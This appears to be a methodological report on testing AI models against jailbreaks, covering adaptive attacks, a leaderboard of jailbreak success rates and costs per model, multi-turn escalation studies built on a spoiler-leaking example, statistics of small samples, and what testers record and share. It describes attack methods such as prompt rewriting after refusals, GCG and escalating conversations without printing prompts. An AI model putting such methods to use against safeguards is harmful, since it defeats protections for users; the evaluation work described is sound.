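A real attacker has no reason to stop after ten exchanges or to use the same method on every model. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites Nasr and colleagues, who tailored attacks to 12 recent defences. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the defences' original tests had reported success rates near zero. A low score against a fixed set of attacks, like one against old conversation scripts, is therefore poor evidence that an adaptive attacker will fail.

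Ehghaghi and colleagues also object that a fixed budget hides how much effort an attack took. If one model complies at once and another only on the tenth try, both count as jailbroken in a test with ten tries. They propose plotting the success rate against the computation the attacker has used. This separates the two models, but the total includes the computation needed to run the target. A larger model can then look harder to break even if it takes the same number of attempts, and someone attacking a hosted model pays the provider's prices instead of running the model themselves.

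Their results on small open models show that the choice of attack can reverse a comparison. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. Against an attack that rewrites its prompt after each refusal, the extra training cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 98% to 75%. Against a set of ready-made templates, the ASR fell only from 86% to 83%, and against GCG it rose from 36% to 67%. Each comparison used the same goals, judge and number of steps, so each may be valid for its own attack. But none alone can show which model is safer against an attacker who can choose which attack to use.

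The research organisation FAR.AI measures the cost of a successful search for jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques, 1,000 random and 500 designed by experts, on four leading models. It looked for *universal* jailbreaks, defined as ones that work on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

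| Model | Random jailbreaks that were universal | Expert jailbreaks that were universal | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | None | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | More than $14,000 |

Expertise raised the share of universal jailbreaks from 6.3% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random search therefore greatly understated what a skilled person could do, but it ranked the two models in the same order. Across the five areas, the experts also did best against these models where random search had done well.

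This supports using controlled tests to rank models, but only against a limited kind of attacker. Both searches drew on the same techniques, and Timm and colleagues excluded methods that keep adjusting an attack in response to the target. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the results as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". An adaptive attacker might still get past Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and might find one much easier to break than the other.

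Each kind of score answers a different question.

| Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| One-shot rate | How often does a single attempt succeed? |
| Any-of-K rate with equal budgets and the same judge | Which model or attack does better for a given amount of effort? |
| Success rate of a skilled, adaptive search | Can a determined attacker get through? |
| Cost of finding a reliable jailbreak | How much effort does a reusable attack require? |

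A developer who wants to know whether an update helped can use either of the first two. If the developer wants to claim that a model will withstand determined attackers, only a serious attempt by such attackers is relevant, and even that can't rule out a better attack later.

Comparing a score from one search with a score from the other has the same problem as comparing a two-year survival rate with a three-year one. Suppose one team had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with the expert jailbreaks and another had tested Grok 4.5 with the random ones. Gemini would have appeared about seven times as vulnerable (46% against 6.3%), even though Grok was more vulnerable in both searches.

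## How should a conversational safety test be designed and reported?

A tester who finds a failure should treat it as a hypothesis, settle the wordings, message orders, budget and judge in advance, and then test it on fresh requests. Even then, the result can look more precise than it is. A study with 1,200 conversations about 40 requests may estimate the average success rate no more precisely than 124 independent conversations would.

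Official guidance covers parts of such a study. The most relevant document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), comes from a network of public bodies in countries such as the UK, the US and Japan. It mainly covers tests of model capabilities and explicitly excludes red-teaming. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, also warns that following it isn't enough for red-teaming. Much of the advice on statistics and record-keeping still applies, but testers have to work out their own rules for testing conversations.

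### From one conversation to a testable claim

Suppose a tester gets a chat model to name the culprit in a detective novel, as in the earlier example, and suspects that the harmless questions beforehand led it to answer. The tester first writes down a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "through the API at default settings, this model reveals culprits more often when the questions become gradually more revealing than when a revealing question comes first." The plan also has to state the goals, conditions, success criterion and counting rule that Chouldechova and colleagues ask for.

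The tester then draws 40 novels at random from a library list and leaves out the one that started the investigation. The reader reported that novel because the model leaked its ending, so including it would raise the success rate. The tester also excludes any novel used to try out the messages. NAAIMES gives similar advice for capability tests, and says that one of the most common and consequential mistakes is to adjust a test on the same items that produce the final results.

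Each conversation has four messages. In the rising order, they ask about the setting, the suspects, the decisive clue and then the detective's accusation. In the other order, they ask about the clue, the suspects, the setting and then the accusation. Every message names the book and makes sense without the earlier replies, so changing the order doesn't break any references.

Only the wording of the last question varies. "Whom does the detective accuse in the last chapter?" and "In the last chapter, which character does the detective accuse?" mean the same thing. "Who is the murderer?" has a different meaning, because fictional detectives sometimes accuse the wrong person. Two people who haven't seen any results should check that all three wordings have the same meaning.

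Three wordings in two orders make six versions. With five runs of each version for each novel, the total is:

$$40 \times 3 \times 2 \times 5 = 1{,}200 \text{ conversations}$$

The tester sends four messages per conversation, with no retries after a refusal, and continues to the fourth reply even if the model has already leaked the ending. A conversation counts as a success if any reply identifies the culprit, and partial leaks get a separate label. If the software crashes, the tester may rerun that conversation once but keeps the record of the crashed run. The tester runs the versions in random order, so that an unannounced model update is unlikely to affect one version more than another.

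NAAIMES recommends checking an automated judge against human judgements on a representative sample. Having the same judge rate an item repeatedly adds little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on one test collection, because the ratings were so similar.

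Finally, the tester *preregisters* the study by filing a dated plan before the first run. Otherwise, the tester could easily run six versions and present the most dramatic one as the main result.

### Using templates

Writing the conversations separately could introduce accidental differences between them. A *parameterised template* avoids this by keeping the text fixed, except for slots for details such as the title and characters, and settings for the wording and message order.

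*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) used this approach for CRA-Bench, a collection of multi-turn conversations. Its templates have settings such as the number of turns and the rate of escalation. Each transcript includes the settings that produced it and a label for the turn where the harmful pattern begins. Fixed random seeds and versioned code let other people regenerate the same conversations.

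The first version of CRA-Bench has 1,200 conversations with eight user messages each. Half build towards harm, and the other half are harmless "twins" on the same topics. Because the lengths are equal, a program can't tell the two halves apart by counting messages. Mishra and colleagues report that counting messages works perfectly on an older collection, CoSafe, because its gradually escalating conversations all have three user messages and its comparison conversations have only one.

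The novel study would also benefit from harmless twins, such as a conversation that ends by asking where the last chapter takes place. If the model refuses that question too, its refusals may have little to do with protecting the culprit's identity. If the judge records the answer as a leak, it is a false alarm.

CRA-Bench tests programs that detect risky conversations, not how often models fail. Its results show that a detector can do well on template conversations but much worse on ones written by people. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard both separated harmful from harmless template conversations almost perfectly. On a collection written by people, Qwen3Guard still scored 0.997, but Llama Guard 3 scored only 0.695, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A tester who relies on templates should also include some conversations that people wrote independently.

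### How much information do 1,200 conversations contain?

Some novels' endings will be easier to get than others, so the 30 conversations about one novel will tend to have similar results. The *intraclass correlation*, $\rho$, measures this similarity as the share of all variation in results that comes from differences between novels. It ranges from 0, where knowing the result of one conversation doesn't help to predict another about the same novel, to 1, where every conversation about a given novel has the same result.

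With $m$ conversations per novel, the *design effect* shows how much this similarity increases the variance of the average:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 29 \times 0.3 = 9.7$$

Dividing 1,200 by 9.7 gives an effective sample of about 124. At a success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{124}} \approx 8.8 \text{ points}$$

Treating all 1,200 conversations as independent would give a margin of 2.8 points, which is about three times too small.

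The value of 0.3 is a reasonable assumption. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which the questions' true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which implies a correlation of one third. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, measured 0.258 with 20 runs per prompt, so its 2,400 runs gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. The tester can estimate the correlation in a pilot and should recalculate it from the final data. The formula is also a simplification, since runs of the same version are probably more alike than runs of different versions.

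This table shows what happens when the tester changes the number of requests or runs.

| Requests | Runs of each version | Conversations | Effective sample | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 240 | 96 | 10.0 points |
| 40 | 5 | 1,200 | 124 | 8.8 points |
| 40 | 10 | 2,400 | 128 | 8.7 points |
| 80 | 5 | 2,400 | 247 | 6.2 points |
| 200 | 1 | 1,200 | 480 | 4.5 points |

Doubling the runs hardly helps, because the effective sample can't exceed $40/0.3$, or about 133, however many runs are added. More runs give a better estimate for each of the 40 novels but no information about other novels. Using 200 novels with one run per version would cut the margin almost in half with the same 1,200 conversations.

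Repeats are still useful for classifying each request reliably, and Larsen recommends more of them at higher temperatures for this purpose. They also help if the tester only wants to know the success rate on these 40 novels, where the margin is about 2.4 points and more runs would reduce it. The 8.8-point margin applies to a claim about detective novels in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction between a model's performance on the questions in a test and its performance on the wider set of similar questions.

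Lowering the temperature to get steadier results can have the opposite effect. In Miller's example, temperature 0 turns every success rate into 0% or 100%, which triples the variation between questions.

### What does a run of refusals rule out?

If a model refuses in all ten runs of a conversation, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. The upper limit comes from finding the rate $p$ at which ten successive refusals would happen only 5% of the time:

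$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.26$$

Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that ruling out a 1% failure rate by this standard takes 299 independent trials without a failure.

The tester can't put 1,200 into this formula, because the conversations aren't independent. Counting novels is safer. If none of the 40 novels leaked in any of its 30 conversations, the formula with 40 trials gives about 7%, meaning that up to about 7% of similar novels might leak at least once in 30 conversations.

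Kaur counts a whole manual red-teaming campaign as one trial, even if the tester sends 100 messages, choosing each after reading the last reply. If the tester fails, the formula rules out only success rates above 95%. A second trial has to start over with no information from the first.

Finding no failures is also no evidence of safety if the test couldn't have detected them. Kaur recommends including a *positive control*, a model known to have the weakness being tested. In the novel study, this could be an older model that often reveals endings. If the judge records no leaks from that model either, the test is probably faulty.

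The test also has to distinguish unsafe models from acceptable ones. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of their previous value. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failed campaign lowers the odds only to two-thirds. The attack success rate against unsafe models is 90% in both cases, so it can't show this difference.

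### Reporting more than the average

Suppose the novel study produces these success rates, each based on 200 conversations.

| Wording of the last question | Rising order | Clue first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 62% | 50% | 12 points |
| Second | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
| Third | 46% | 40% | 6 points |

The average is 50%, but the report should also give all six rates and their range, from 40% to 62%. Some of that range is due to chance, since under the assumptions above, six versions with the same true rate would typically show a gap of 7 or 8 points between the highest and lowest measured rates. The range also covers only these three wordings, and a fourth could fall outside it.

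The report should show how the successes were distributed across novels too, because the average can hide large differences between them.

Averaged over the wordings, the rising order succeeds 10.7 points more often. The tester should calculate this difference for each novel and then average the 40 results. Miller recommends such paired comparisons because they remove differences in difficulty between questions. If order has the same effect on every novel, the margin of error is about 4.7 points. If the effect varies between novels with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin is about 7.8. Either way, the data support an order effect. If the tester had used a different set of 40 novels for each order, the margin would have been about 13 points and the same difference would have been inconclusive.

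The tester can check whether the order effect depends on wording by comparing the size of the effect under each wording. The effect is 14 points with the second wording and 6 with the third, a gap of 8 points. But the margin of error on that gap is at least 11.6 points, so the tester can't tell whether order matters more for one wording than for the other. Reducing the margin to 4.7 points would take about six times as many conversations.

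A *mixed model* can test all the wordings together. It estimates the chance of success, $p$, from the wording, the order, their combination and the novel:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b_{\text{wording}} + c_{\text{order}} + d_{\text{wording, order}} + u_{\text{novel}}$$

If the $d$ terms are all zero, changing the order multiplies the odds of success by the same factor for every wording. The $u$ term allows some novels to be easier than others, and a fuller version would also let the order effect differ between novels. NIST reports that mixed models often give more precise estimates than simple averages, but they require more assumptions. Because the model uses odds, it can show no interaction even when the order effect in percentage points varies between wordings, so readers still need the table of rates.

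Forty novels is also slightly too few for the usual statistical corrections. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard minimum as about 50 groups, because the corrections tend to understate uncertainty with fewer. The tester could instead use a randomisation test, in which a program randomly keeps or swaps the labels of the two orders for each novel, then recalculates the average difference. Thousands of repetitions show how often chance produces a difference at least as large as the real one. *Who Gets Named* compares models in a similar way, with 20,000 shuffles of the results within each prompt.

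### What should the tester record?

Readers need to know what each number counts. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a reply more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had drawn five replies per prompt, but the card didn't give the total number of harmful replies. Readers could calculate the share of prompts that produced a harmful reply, but not the share of replies that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both its exact numerator and denominator.

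The instructions that testers receive are also part of the method. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, with time limits ranging from thirty minutes to two weeks. They then ran 22,500 simulated attacks, varying the instructions but keeping the attacker model and procedure the same. Several properties of the instructions predicted the success rate. The attackers were language models, so we don't know how large the effect would be for people. Still, publishing the instructions has little downside if they contain no sensitive details.

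NAAIMES recommends keeping full logs of the tested model and the judge, and recording the model version, provider, code version and settings. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, also asks evaluators to document changes they make during a test. The record of a conversational safety test should include the following:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every transcript, including failed, abandoned and broken attempts | Readers can count attempts as well as successes |
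| Date and time, exact model version and provider | The system may change later |
| App or API, temperature, reasoning effort, memory and filters | These can change the replies |
| System prompt, or a note that it is unknown | The model reads it before the first message |
| Testers' instructions, experience and time limit | A second team needs them to repeat the search |
| Judge's instructions, version and agreement with people | Another judge may count different replies |
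| Budget, counting rule and stopping rule | They determine what the success rate means |
| Template settings, random seeds and code version | Others can rebuild the conversations |
| Changes after the first run, with reasons | Readers can separate planned from unplanned choices |

### Letting other people check sensitive transcripts

A tester could publish the novel study in full, but not a study of weapon instructions. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developer. The public would get a general description of the method and data, while trusted bodies and developers could receive the jailbreaks through secure channels.

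Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, link the strength of a claim to who can check it. Authors would publish their materials if that was safe, and otherwise show them to a confidential panel. If they could do neither, the paper could mention the result as context but couldn't use it to argue that a model was safe to release.

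For the most dangerous material, the panel would have five to seven members from universities and government institutes. Members would step aside if they had worked with the authors in the past five years, and the system would log who opened the files. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that this would need secure facilities and legal agreements that NeurIPS doesn't have. Their proposed pilot would handle at most five papers a year, so most studies would need a simpler arrangement.

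One or two vetted checkers could still do a useful audit without reading everything. If a checker reads 60 randomly chosen recorded successes and agrees with all of them, the checker can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the recorded successes are wrong by their own standard. The checker should also read a random sample of the recorded failures, since the judge may have missed some harmful replies. The checker should choose both samples, because a tester could pick the clearest cases.

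An independent body could also keep the prompts private and run the tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a new US programme that tests models on unseen data, which could also work for jailbreak prompts. The programme will start with models that process both images and text.

### Is this too expensive, and does it leave room for ingenuity?

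Running the conversations needn't cost much. Young's automated attack on ten models cost about 8 cents per message, and at that price the 4,800 messages in the novel study would cost about $370. A more expensive model could multiply that figure, but the larger cost is likely to be people's time to write and compare the wordings, check the judge and read transcripts. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) attributes evaluators' frequent failure to read their logs carefully to the expense and a lack of accountability.

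A tester with little money should cut repeat runs first. Running each version once would reduce the study from 1,200 conversations to 240 and widen the margin of error on the average only from 8.8 to 10.0 points. The tester could then repeat a small random sample to see how often results change between runs. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises similar advice from France's evaluation institute, which recommends identifying the decision the result will inform, starting with a light test, and going further only if that test finds something.

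The objection that scripts lose the ingenuity of human testers is stronger, because a script can't follow up on an odd reply. The search for attacks should therefore not be restricted to templates. Testers can search freely before the study begins, then use a script to measure how widely their discovery applies.

If the aim is to measure what skilled people can do, the tester should repeat the human search. For example, ten people could each try the same eight goals, with the same instructions and time limit and without seeing each other's notes. That would make 80 campaigns, including the unsuccessful ones. If all 80 were independent, the margin of error at a 50% success rate would be about 11 percentage points. The real margin would be wider because some people are better at this than others and some goals are easier.
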